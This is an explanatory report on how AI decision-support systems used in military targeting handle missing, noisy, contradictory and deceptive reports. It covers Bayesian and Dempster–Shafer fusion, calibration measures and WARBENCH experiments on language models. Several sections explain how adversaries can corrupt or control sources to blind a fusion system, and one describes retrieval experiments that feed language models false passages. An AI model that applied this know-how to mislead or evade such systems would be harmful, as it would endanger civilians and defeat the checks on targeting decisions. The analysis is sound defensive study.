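# How AI decision-support systems fail under contradictory, noisy and deceptive information

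## What these systems do with reports, and how their failures are measured

An AI decision-support system is software that combines information about a situation and gives an assessment or a recommendation to a person, who then decides. Armed forces use such systems to sort intelligence, plan supplies and choose targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, name Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and the American Maven Smart System as examples. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish three kinds of support: describing a situation (filtering and flagging information), predicting what will happen next (such as where enemy troops will move) and recommending an action (such as which target to strike or which plan to follow). One system may provide any or all of these.

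These systems have to work with wartime information that arrives late and in pieces, and some of it is lies. Human staffs made grave mistakes with such information long before these systems existed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. A system's error rate therefore means little unless it is compared with that of the staff it assists.

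### From a report to a decision

Suppose a military staff wants to know whether there is a missile launcher in a village. A drone films a long vehicle under netting beside a barn. That footage is a report, which here means any item of information the system takes in, whether a sensor reading, an intercepted message, a document or a human account.

An image recogniser, a program trained on labelled pictures, usually processes the footage first. It draws a box round the vehicle and attaches the label "launcher" and a score. It passes on only the label, score, place and time, so an analyst has to open the video to see the netting and the poor light.

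Next the system has to connect the sighting with its other reports, which may include an intercepted radio message about "the long truck" and an informant's account of soldiers moving into the barn. It must determine that all three concern the same vehicle. It can mistakenly count one vehicle twice or merge reports about two villages with similar names.

The next step is fusion, which combines several reports into one estimate. A statistical fusion program starts with a probability that a launcher is there and raises or lowers it with each report, by an amount that depends on how reliable that kind of source has been. A language model can also combine reports. A search program fetches relevant documents for it, a step called retrieval, and the model uses them to write an assessment, perhaps with a percentage at the end. An engineer can trace which report moved the statistical program's estimate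 and by how much, although the estimate is only as good as the reliabilities that somebody entered. A language model provides no such record. It may write an explanation of its answer, but the explanation is also generated text and may not match how the model arrived at the answer.

Either way, the output is something like "launcher present, 85%". A recommendation also depends on which aircraft or battery is in range, how soon it could fire, and who lives next to the barn, so it can be bad even when the estimate is right. A ranking algorithm or a language model may combine this information into a list of options.

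A person decides whether to act on a decision-support system's output. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, says that these systems do not "make" decisions but often influence them significantly. Blanchard and Bruun base their comparison with autonomous weapons on this human step. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas a decision-support system that makes the same mistake does harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. The distinction is less clear than it sounds, because the same equipment can work both ways. The Patriot air-defence system leaves the decision to fire to its operator in manual mode and fires by itself in automatic mode. A system that ranks targets also influences what its users look at, and so may well affect where the next drone goes and which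 reports come in later.

The data company Palantir builds the US military's Maven Smart System, which covers this whole path on one interface. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the version at the US command for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image recognisers put a yellow box round possible targets in satellite and drone video, analysts check the labels, and another algorithm ranks the forces that could strike. Language models answer analysts' questions and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reports that all US combatant commands use Maven. Officials cited in Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) say it handles about 6 million pages of text a day. Officials quoted in Harper's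 *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) say it has over 100,000 users, twice the number in January, and credit it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran. That is roughly one target every four minutes, though many people work in parallel. Palantir says in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026) that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. These figures measure volume and speed. CSIS asserts that the speed does not reduce rigour or judgement, but gives no figure for how often the labels or rankings are right.

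### Missing, noisy, contradictory, deceptive

If cloud covers the village and the drone turns back without a report, a good system would stay close to its earlier estimate and show how old that estimate is. The lack of a detection is evidence that no launcher is there only if a sensor looked and would probably have detected one, a condition that is easy to overlook. Gaps are also uneven. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, warns that the availability of sensors can skew the data. For example, if drones patrol only the northern road, they will detect launchers only there.

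Noise is error or irrelevant material that nobody put there on purpose. The recogniser mistakes a grain trailer for a launcher, a translator garbles the name of the village, or fifty pages about the harvest arrive with the one page about the barn. Friendly sources are noisy too. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the US Army's routine reports on its own fuel and ammunition have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. The effect of noise tends to shrink as reports accumulate, provided that the sources are independent, meaning that one source's error does not make another's more likely. Ten frames from a camera with a smudged lens are not independent, because the same smudge affects them all.

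Now suppose the footage shows a launcher beside the barn at noon, but a villager says by telephone that the yard was empty at noon. The reports contradict each other because they cannot both be true. If the villager had been talking about the evening, there would be no contradiction, because the launcher could have left by then. A system that loses track of times will therefore find conflicts where none exist and miss real ones. The commander needs to know that the reports conflict, as well as which is probably right. If a language model settles on one version and leaves the other out of its summary, the commander will not learn of the conflict from that summary.

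In the fourth condition, the adversary has parked a plywood launcher beside the barn and told a radio operator to talk about it. This is deception, meaning false or selective information that someone supplies on purpose to produce a wrong conclusion. Deception can work without noise or contradiction. Here the footage is sharp, the intercept is clear, and the two agree, so a fusion rule that raises its estimate when sources agree will raise it. Deception can also work without a falsehood, as when an adversary leaves a real launcher in plain view so that nobody searches the next village. More reports help against noise because accidental errors point in different directions, but an adversary chooses the direction and can target whichever source the system weights most heavily.

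Researchers can reproduce much of this with text. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that answer questions from retrieved passages, and sorted the passages into four kinds: those that support the right answer, those that support a wrong one, those that are on topic but don't settle the question, and those that are unrelated. Researchers can simulate a missing decisive report by withholding the supporting passage, noise by surrounding it with unrelated passages, and contradiction by setting it beside a passage that supports a wrong answer. Deception is harder to simulate this way. Another language model wrote the false passages in *NOVA* to order, so they test how a model handles a falsehood, but not how it handles an opponent who studies the system, sees what failed and tries again.

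### Accuracy, confidence and the gap between them

Accuracy is the share of a system's answers that are right. It can be misleading on its own. If 2 villages in 100 hold a launcher, a program that always answers "no launcher" is 98% accurate but useless. Measuring accuracy also requires knowing the right answers. Experimenters know them because they set the questions. In a war, the wreckage after a strike may show whether a village held a launcher, but if nobody strikes the village, the answer may never be known.

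Stated confidence is the probability a system reports that its answer is right. A language model typically includes it as a percentage in its text, while an image recogniser outputs a score. A score of 0.9 that the object in the frame is a launcher does not mean there is a 90% chance that a launcher is in the village now, or a 90% chance that a strike would be justified.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a system is well calibrated, about nine in ten of its 90% assessments turn out to be correct. Nobody can check this on a single assessment; it takes a pile of them. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence (Liu and colleagues use ten groups), finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups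 more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a system makes 100 assessments like the launcher one. It assigns 90% confidence to 60 of them, and 36 of those are right. It assigns 60% confidence to the other 40, and 22 of those are right.

| Stated confidence | Assessments | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 36 | 60% | 0.30 |
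| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that treats an ECE above 0.25 as unsatisfactory. This hypothetical system is below that threshold, even though it is wrong two times in five when it is most confident. The small error in the other group lowers the average, although the most confident group matters most. ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, because it measures the size of each gap but not its sign. An underconfident system that reports 60% confidence and is right 80% of the time also scores 0.20.

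A system is overconfident when its stated confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are right. It can become overconfident without raising its confidence, if its accuracy falls. Suppose the 60 assessments at 90% date from a quiet month with clear skies and honest informants, and 54 of them were right, so confidence matched accuracy. Then the reports begin to conflict, and only 36 in 60 are right, but the system still issues assessments at 90% and the operator sees no change on the screen. Lowering confidence would not necessarily fix this, since at 80% it would still be 20 points above accuracy. Liu and colleagues observed something close to the first pattern, in which confidence does not change, in two small open models. When they put two passages for a wrong answer beside one for the right answer, calibration got worse while average confidence stayed about the same. To detect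 this effect, an experiment has to record both accuracy and confidence, with good reports and with bad ones.

Confidence should also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The standard measure of this is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. The system in the table scores about 0.52, counting ties as half, because its 90% answers are hardly more likely to be right than its 60% answers.

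A system's confidence scores can rank its answers well but be badly calibrated, or the reverse. If a system gives 95% confidence to 50 answers that are all right and 85% to 50 that are all wrong, its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its ECE is 0.45, and a commander who trusts the 85% answers will be wrong every time. If it instead gives 58% to every answer and is right 58 times in 100, its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

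An analyst deciding which of 200 detections to check first needs the system to rank them well. For a decision about one village, where someone must weigh the chance of error against the harm to people in the next house, the system's stated probability also has to match how often it is right. If a system ranks well, engineers can sometimes use its past record to correct its probabilities, but the correction works only while conditions resemble that record. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that conflict obstructs the collection of complete, relevant and accurate data, so autonomous military systems cannot always be expected to perform in the field as they did in testing. A correction worked out on an exercise range may fail in the field for the same reason.

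### Three questions and the evidence for them

How much accuracy do these systems lose when reports are missing, unreliable or in conflict? Does their confidence fall with their accuracy? And what can an adversary gain by feeding them false reports?

Several kinds of evidence are available, but none covers all three questions well. Theory can establish what an ideal combiner of reports would conclude, given assumptions about the sources that may not hold in a war. Experiments on models, such as the military scenario benchmark WARBENCH, can measure accuracy and calibration because the correct answers are known, but the situations are invented. Only experiments with people can show how often a wrong output leads to a wrong decision, and the harm depends on that step. Incidents, such as one involving a false report about a Chinese ship, prove that a failure can happen outside the laboratory,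 but they seldom show how often, because few people record the cases in which nothing goes wrong. Official documents and expert analyses record the concerns of armed forces and those who study them, which may be well founded even if no one has yet measured the problem.

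## What the theory of combining reports predicts

How much confidence a set of reports justifies depends on how often each source is right, whether the sources' errors are correlated, and how likely it is that an adversary is feeding them false information. A system that states more confidence than these factors justify is overconfident. Calculating the justified confidence can't show how often real systems are overconfident, but it shows where to look, and some of the errors are large enough to work out by hand.

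### Weighing reports by likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a claim mean a probability of 4/5, or 80%. The rule is:

odds after a report = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a village is as likely to hold a missile launcher as not, so the odds start at 1 to 1. Each source is right 80% of the time whether or not a launcher is there, so it reports "present" with probability 0.8 if there is a launcher and 0.2 if there isn't. The likelihood ratio of a "present" report is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and one such report moves the odds to 4 to 1.

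If the sources are independent, their ratios multiply. Three reports of "present" give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or 98.5%. A report of "absent" has a ratio of 1/4, so it cancels one report of "present". Two reports for and one against therefore give 4 to 1, or 80%, as do six for and five against, or a single report of "present". Contradiction between honest, equally reliable sources needs no special treatment, but a system may deserve no more confidence after reading eleven reports than after reading one.

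The starting odds matter too. If only 2 villages in 100 hold a launcher, the odds start at 1 to 49. One report of "present" then raises the probability to about 8%, and three raise it to 57%. A system that assumes even odds when launchers are rare will be overconfident even if it handles every report correctly.

A missing report also has a likelihood ratio. If the drone looked and found nothing, the ratio is 1/4, and the probability of a launcher drops from 50% to 20%. If cloud turned the drone back, the ratio is 1, because cloud is as likely over a village with a launcher as over one without. Suppose cloud turns back half of all flights, and the system gets no report and doesn't know why. The probability of getting no report is 0.6 if the launcher is there and 0.9 if it isn't, so the probability of a launcher should drop to 40%. A system that treats every missing report as a search that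 found nothing will give 20% instead.

The same method covers a witness who may be lying. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, works through a case in which someone draws a ball from one of two boxes. Seeing that the ball is white gives a likelihood ratio of about 13 in favour of one box. If the only evidence is a report from a witness who rolls a die and lies on a six, the ratio drops to about 3.8. With this witness it could never exceed 5 (5/6 divided by 1/6), however conclusive the ball itself would have been. Many weaker pieces of independent evidence are weakened less by such doubts than one very strong piece is, which is a good reason to want several sources unless the same doubt applies to all of them.

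Turning odds into a decision requires comparing how bad the two possible mistakes are. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) sets out the standard rule. If correct decisions do no harm and a false alarm is nine times as bad as a missed launcher, the best policy is to decide "present" only when the odds exceed 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. One report isn't enough, but two independent reports are (16 to 1, or 94%). The theory doesn't supply the figure of nine, so someone has to judge how much worse it is to hit a barn with a family in it than to miss a launcher.

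### Counting one observation twice

Suppose a drone operator, an intelligence summary and a news site all report a launcher, but the summary and the news site both got it from the drone operator. There is only one observation, so the right confidence is 80%. A system that treats the reports as independent will multiply three likelihood ratios of 4 and give a confidence of 98.5%. With ten copies of the report, it would give 99.9999%, although such reports would still be wrong one time in five.

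The copies inflate the system's confidence but don't change its accuracy, which is 80% with or without them. Three independent sources do improve accuracy, since their majority is right 89.6% of the time. All three agree in 52% of cases, and the correct confidence is then 98.5%. In the other 48% they split two to one, and the correct confidence is 80%. The average confidence is 89.6%, which matches the accuracy. Copies always agree, so a system that mistakes them for independent sources gives a confidence of 98.5% every time but is right 80% of the time, which is an expected calibration error of 0.185.

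Independence doesn't mean that sources disagree. Good sources often agree because they are observing the same thing; only their errors have to be unconnected.

A staff can often only suspect that reports share an origin. If there is a one-in-ten chance that three agreeing reports come from one observation, and otherwise they are independent, their combined ratio falls from 64 to about 20 and the correct confidence from 98.5% to 95%. If the chance is one in two, the ratio is about 6 and the confidence 86%. A system can also overcorrect. If it treats three independent reports as copies, it will give a confidence of 80% instead of 98.5%, and a commander may then wait for confirmation that has already arrived.

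A statistical fusion program can make this correction only if somebody records where each report came from. Whether language models notice shared origins in text has to be tested by experiment. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) note in *Too good to be true* that engineers often just assume measurements are independent.

### One adversary behind every source

Now add a deceiver. With probability 0.3, one adversary controls all the sources and makes each of them report "present", whether or not there is a launcher. With probability 0.7 nobody interferes, and the sources are independent and 80% accurate as before. The probability of receiving n reports of "present" and none of "absent" is:

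- if the launcher is present: P = 0.7 × 0.8^n + 0.3
- if the launcher is absent: A = 0.7 × 0.2^n + 0.3

From even starting odds, the correct confidence that the launcher is present is P / (P + A). With three reports, P is 0.658 and A is 0.306, so the confidence is 68%.

| Unanimous reports | Confidence if one ignores deception | Correct confidence | Probability that the adversary is in control |
|---|---|---|---|
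| 1 | 80% | 66% | 46% |
| 2 | 94% | 70% | 56% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 68% | 62% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 64% | 72% |
| 10 | 99.9999% | 56% | 89% |

Beyond a certain point, more agreement lowers confidence, because honest sources make mistakes and rarely all agree. Even if the launcher is there, ten honest sources with 80% accuracy will all report it only about 11% of the time, whereas the adversary can make all ten report it every time. Each further report of "present" strengthens the case for a launcher if the sources are honest, but it also makes it less likely that they are. From the third report on, the second effect is larger and confidence falls. With enough unanimous reports, it returns to its starting point of 50%, because reports that the adversary dictates carry no information about the village.

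If a decision requires 90% confidence, no number of unanimous reports is enough here, since confidence peaks at 70%. A system that ignored deception would reach 90% after two reports. Ignoring deception is worse if the system also decides when to stop collecting reports. Kallas describes the classical sequential test, which collects observations until the odds cross an upper or a lower limit. With an upper limit of 9 to 1, a test that ignored deception would stop after two reports, so later reports from honest sources would have no effect.

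In this model, two reports of "present" and one of "absent" give a probability of 80% for "present", which is more than any unanimous set can give. The adversary makes every source report "present", so a single report of "absent" proves that the adversary isn't in control. Building this into a system as a rule would be a mistake, because an adversary who learned of it would let one source dissent, and dissent would no longer rule out the adversary's control.

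The model also assumes that deception is equally likely with and without a launcher. An adversary may have more reason to fake launchers where there are none. If deception occurs only in empty villages, again with probability 0.3, ten unanimous reports of "present" are evidence that there is no launcher, and they lower the confidence to 26%.

Gunn and colleagues published the general result for any measurement with a hidden failure that produces consistent readings. In their police line-up example, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, figures they estimated from an experiment in which people watched a staged crime. They assumed that 1% of line-ups are biased and that each witness at a biased line-up picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. The probability of guilt then starts to fall after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches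 95%. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three. They compare this with a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to convict.

These results come from calculations rather than observations of real line-ups, and Gunn and colleagues chose the rate and strength of the bias. They also treat a line-up as either completely fair or badly biased, and acknowledge that if line-ups had a range of smaller biases, the result would depend heavily on how common each one was. If the faulty measurement keeps some accuracy, confidence falls for a while and then climbs back towards certainty as results accumulate. Agreement permanently loses its value only if the failure removes all the information, as a deceiver who controls every source can arrange.

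Even so, a small chance of failure can matter. If sources are 80% accurate and there is a 1% chance that a deceiver controls all of them, the confidence that unanimous reports justify peaks at about 97% with four reports and falls with further reports. Gunn and colleagues conclude that a rule for acting once enough sources agree also needs an upper limit, above which agreement is a reason to check the sources. A targeting system that requires "at least three sources" has no such limit.

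### How many corrupted sources make reports worthless

An adversary may control only some of the sources. Engineers call these sources Byzantine and have studied them mostly in sensor networks, where many devices send yes-or-no reports to a fusion centre that combines them. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, note that military surveillance was the original motivation for such networks. Much of the later work concerns radios that share a frequency band and pool their readings to detect whether the licensed user is transmitting.

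Suppose an adversary has corrupted a fraction *a* of the sources, and the fusion centre doesn't know which. Every source's own reading is 80% accurate, but the corrupted sources report the opposite of what they read, so their reports are right 20% of the time. A report from a randomly chosen source is right with probability 0.8 × (1 − a) + 0.2 × a. This equals 0.5 when half the sources are corrupted, and the fusion centre can then do no better than it would by ignoring the reports. Kailkhura and colleagues prove that the threshold is one half whatever the accuracy of the sources, as long as the corrupted ones read the situation as accurately as the honest ones and act independently of one another.

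If corrupted sources know the truth and always lie, a random report is right with probability 0.8 × (1 − a), where a is the share of sources that are corrupted. This probability falls to 0.5 when a is 0.375, so corrupting 37.5% of the sources is enough to make a random report no more reliable than a coin flip. Marano, Matta and Tong assumed in an earlier analysis that the attacker knows the truth. Kailkhura and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic but useful as a bound. It may be less unrealistic in a war than in a radio network, since an army usually knows where its own launchers are.

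Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2015), in *Byzantine Attack and Defense in Cognitive Radio Networks*, a survey, give a formula that covers both cases:

blinding fraction = h / (h + c)

Here h is the probability that an honest source detects a real target minus the probability that it raises a false alarm, and c is the same difference for what the corrupted sources themselves observe. If honest sources are 80% accurate, h is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The threshold fraction is then 50% if c is also 0.6, and 0.6/1.6 = 37.5% if the corrupted sources know the truth, which makes c equal to 1. Corrupted sources can also pool their readings before they lie. If three of them, each 80% accurate, take a majority vote, the result is right 89.6% of the time and the threshold falls to 43%.

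The formula implies that deception takes fewer liars when honest reports are noisy, as they are in wartime. If honest sources are 95% accurate, liars who know the truth need to make up 47% of the sources. If honest sources are only 60% accurate, the liars need about 17%. Noise also makes liars harder to detect, as Zhang and colleagues point out, because honest sources that make mistakes look much like dishonest ones.

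An adversary who controls more than half the sources should have them lie only some of the time, because if most reports are wrong, a fusion centre that realises this can reverse its conclusion. Kallas similarly notes that a single detector that does worse than chance becomes useful again if its user inverts its answers. By a result of Kailkhura and colleagues, if 80% of the sources are corrupted and each flips 62.5% of its readings, the reports contain no information. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines* (Abrardo, Barni and colleagues, 2015) also reports cases in which corrupted sources do more damage by making their reports uninformative than by flipping every one.

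Corrupted sources may not need to lie to do harm. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack in which corrupted sources repeat reports chosen at random from the honest sources. Repeating them helps the corrupted sources escape notice. It also means that some honest reports are in effect counted more than once, which reduces the variety of independent observations that makes pooling worthwhile.

Corruption does damage well below the threshold. Suppose each source independently has a 0.3 probability of being corrupted, and a corrupted source reports the opposite of its readings. The average accuracy of a report falls from 80% to 62%, and its likelihood ratio from 4 to about 1.6. Three unanimous reports then justify 81% confidence, but a system that trusts its sources would state 98.5%, which takes nine unanimous reports to justify. Additional reports still help, and ten justify 99.3%. When there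 was instead a 30% chance that one adversary controlled everything, ten unanimous reports justified 56%. A staff that knows only that "30% of the reporting is compromised" can't tell which of these figures applies to it.

Whether a fusion centre can find the corrupted sources also depends on how many there are. *Collaborative Spectrum Sensing in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (2010), by Rawat and colleagues, shows that above a certain fraction of attackers, no scheme based on the sources' reputations gains anything. It also proposes a method of identifying attackers and excluding their reports, and finds that this can remove them quickly. Such methods suit radio networks, where the same devices answer the same question repeatedly, but are less suited to a village informant who may report only twice. Attackers can also protect their reputations. Zhang and colleagues describe some that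 report honestly whenever suspicion of them rises and resume lying once it has fallen.

### Zadeh's example and the rules for conflict

Some fusion systems use Dempster–Shafer theory. Unlike ordinary probability, it lets a source assign belief to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. For example, an analyst who sees only that a vehicle is large can assign 0.6 to "launcher or grain trailer" without splitting the 0.6 between the two. Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying each belief of one by each belief of the other. If two claims are compatible, the rule assigns the product to the possibilities they share. If they are incompatible, it discards the product. It then scales up the remaining products so that they add to 1.

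The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh devised a well-known counterexample. Two doctors examine a patient. One assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The products are:

- meningitis and concussion: 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, incompatible
- meningitis and tumour: 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, incompatible
- tumour and concussion: 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, incompatible
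- tumour and tumour: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, compatible

The rule discards 0.9999 of the total and divides the remaining 0.0001 by itself. The result is a belief of 1 that the patient has a tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009) shows that the result is the same however little belief each doctor gives to a tumour, as long as it is above zero. In a targeting system, the equivalent would be a program that takes reports from two analysts who strongly disagree about a vehicle and identifies it with certainty as a third type that both thought very unlikely.

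Defenders of the rule usually reply that users should check how much the sources conflict before accepting its result, and should discount unreliable sources before combining them. Discounting means moving part of a source's belief to "any of the three", in case the source is unreliable. If each doctor is reliable with probability 0.9, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion 47% each and the tumour about 1%, with the rest undecided. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that there is no theoretical way to decide in advance when to trust the rule's result, and that discounting must not be improvised to fix a problem after it appears. This objection is fair if users tune the inputs until the answer looks right, but much weaker if the discount comes from the doctors' past record.

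Another defence is that the inputs are at fault. One doctor gives concussion a belief of exactly zero and the other gives meningitis zero, which rules out both and leaves only the tumour. Bayes' rule would reach the same conclusion from likelihoods with the same zeros. If each doctor instead assigns 0.98 to their preferred diagnosis and 0.01 to each of the others, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion just under 50% each and the tumour 0.5%. *DSmT* objects that Haenni's defence of the rule solves a modified version of the example and leaves the original open. But if the original inputs claim a certainty that no doctor has, modifying them is a reasonable answer. Unintended zeros are still a practical danger, because software can produce them, for instance by rounding or by omitting the less likely labels.

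Several other rules keep the conflicting belief instead of discarding it. *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* compares some of them on a milder version of the example, with 0.9 and 0.1. With Zadeh's own numbers they give:

| Rule | What happens to the conflicting belief | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | The rule discards it and rescales the rest | Tumour 1 |
| Smets | It stays unassigned, since the true cause may not be on the list | Tumour 0.0001, unassigned 0.9999 |
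| Yager | It goes to "any of the three" | Tumour 0.0001, any of the three 0.9999 |
| Dubois and Prade | Each product goes to "one or the other" | Meningitis or concussion 0.9801, meningitis or tumour 0.0099, concussion or tumour 0.0099, tumour 0.0001 |
| Murphy | The rule averages the doctors' beliefs first, then applies Dempster's rule | Meningitis 0.4999, concussion 0.4999, tumour 0.0002 |

Researchers are still adding to this list. *A Novel Method for Pignistic Information Fusion in the View of Z-number* (2025) proposes a rule that gives 0.4999 to each of the two favoured causes, and presents this as the reasonable result. Like the older comparisons, it judges a rule by whether the answer to a made-up example looks sensible. This test can expose a bad rule, but it can't show which rule would be right most often on real reports. Some of the critics also promote their own rule, the "hybrid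 DSm rule". *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* reports that it gives the same result as Dubois and Prade's rule on this example.

The choice of rule affects what a commander would learn. Averaging gives the same output when two doctors contradict each other as when they agree that the patient could have either condition. Dubois and Prade's rule preserves the disagreement by concluding mainly that the patient has one condition or the other. Smets's version allows for a possibility that nobody listed. For example, a camera might show the shape of a launcher while the radar return is far too weak for that much metal. If the system's list includes only launchers, trailers and tankers, a large unassigned belief might prompt someone to consider a plywood decoy.

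Like multiplying likelihood ratios, Dempster's rule can produce too much confidence when sources aren't independent. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) describes it as a rule for independent and equally reliable sources. If two doctors have read the same mistaken laboratory result, their reports won't conflict, and the rule will assign their shared conclusion more confidence than either doctor did.

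### What a user would have to know

All these calculations depend on numbers that somebody has to supply. For three unanimous reports from sources that are 80% accurate, the correct confidence is 98.5% if deception is impossible, 97% if there is a 1% chance that one adversary controls all the sources, 84% if that chance is 10%, and 68% if it is 30%. An intelligence officer may have good reasons to think deception is likely in a particular village, but would find it hard to justify 10% rather than 30%. If a strike requires 95% confidence, it would be allowed at a 1% chance of such control but not at 10%.

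Reliability is easier to estimate, since a source builds up a record, but the record may be short or come from quieter conditions. An analysis can therefore treat the error rate as unknown. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) does this for a case in which one witness reports a rare event and many others report ordinary ones. It assumes as little as possible about how often witnesses are wrong or how rare the event is, and averages over the possible values. This averaging usually lowers confidence in agreement. Suppose three sources have the same accuracy, which is equally likely to be 95% or 65%. The average is still 80%, but three agreeing reports justify only 96% confidence, compared with 98.5% if the accuracy were known to be 80%, because all three sources may be only 65% accurate.

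Models of corrupted sensors require other knowledge. Kailkhura and colleagues assume that the fusion centre knows the starting probabilities and what fraction of the sources are corrupted, but not which ones. They suggest it could learn the fraction by observing reports over time. Kallas compares fusion centres that know the exact number of corrupted sources, only an average or a maximum, or almost nothing. Since a real centre wouldn't know how the attacker behaves either, Kallas has it guess the attacker's strategy, then uses game theory to work out how well each side does when both play their best. This is more realistic than assuming the attacker's behaviour is fixed, but someone must still specify what each side can do and what it wants, and a deception may succeed because nobody thought of it.

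Testing can't fully replace this knowledge. In *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, Kott and Milks (2016) discuss RAID, a DARPA program for estimating enemy positions and intentions. They point out that a fusion system's error depends on the observers and the deceiver as well as on the software. A system that passes a test against one deceiver may fail against another. They propose comparing the software with a standard, such as a human staff, that receives the same reports, so that a skilful deceiver makes the task harder for both. The result of this comparison holds for new deceivers only if the software and the staff respond to each deception in nearly the same way. An adversary who can study the software has an incentive to look for deceptions that fool it but would not fool the staff.

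## Experiments on accuracy when reports are missing, noisy or contradictory

The most direct way to measure how much bad information harms a system's performance is to give the system the same problem twice, once with good reports and once with damaged ones. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with language models that draft military plans. Other researchers have done it with programs that label vehicles and people in images, and such plans rely partly on those labels.

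### Missing and replaced facts in military scenarios

WARBENCH is a set of 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. Li and colleagues took the facts from databases of wars and legal cases, reduced large wars to single engagements, and replaced the names of countries and places with general descriptions. When historical sources disagreed, they used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to resolve the discrepancies, and human experts later reviewed the scenario. They also discarded scenarios that models seemed to have memorised, although the stricter of their two checks works only on open models.

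One scenario resembles the 2008 battle for N'Djamena, the capital of Chad. The model commands government troops around the presidential palace. Rebels have put heavy weapons on the top three floors of a six-storey building and cut the road to the airport. A maternity hospital sheltering more than 800 people stands behind the building, across a 30-metre courtyard. The government has four tanks with 18 shells between them, and a dust storm has cut visibility from the air to less than 1.5 kilometres. The model has to write a plan for reopening the road that covers troops, timing and the danger to the hospital.

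Three language models (GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2) marked each plan out of 10, giving up to 3 points for choosing the right targets, 3 for allocating forces, 2 for timing and 2 for protecting friendly troops. The average of their marks, divided by 10, is the plan's "decision quality", which ranges from 0 to 1.

Li and colleagues tested nine models in January and February 2026. With complete scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.84. Three models small enough to run on a laptop, as a unit without a connection might need, scored between 0.17 and 0.22. Difficult surroundings lowered scores even when no information was missing. Claude scored 0.94 in open or desert terrain and 0.80 in cities. Models also failed to connect facts they had been given. For the N'Djamena scenario, DeepSeek-V3.2 proposed tricking the rebels with a false radio warning of a helicopter attack.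 Li and colleagues point out that the rebels would know helicopters couldn't attack in the dust storm.

The team then damaged the scenarios in two ways. In one set of tests, it deleted 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the sentences. In the other, it replaced the same percentages of "tactical data points" with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. Every model received the same deletions and replacements. Claude's scores included these:

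| Scenario given to Claude Opus 4.6 | Decision quality | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.84 | – |
| 20% of sentences missing | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| 40% of sentences missing | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| 60% of sentences missing | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| 40% of data points contradictory | 0.48 | 0.36 |

Deleting 40% of the sentences lowered Claude's score by 0.10, and deleting another 20% lowered it by a further 0.22. Replacing 40% of the data points with contradictory ones lowered it slightly more than deleting 60% of the sentences. Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest model, fell from 0.17 to 0.06 when 40% of the data points were contradictory. It lost fewer points than Claude but a larger share of its starting score (65% against 43%). The paper's conclusion describes a "catastrophic performance collapse under 40% information degradation". For Claude, that fits the contradictory scenarios but not the incomplete ones, where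 it kept 88% of its score with 40% of the sentences deleted.

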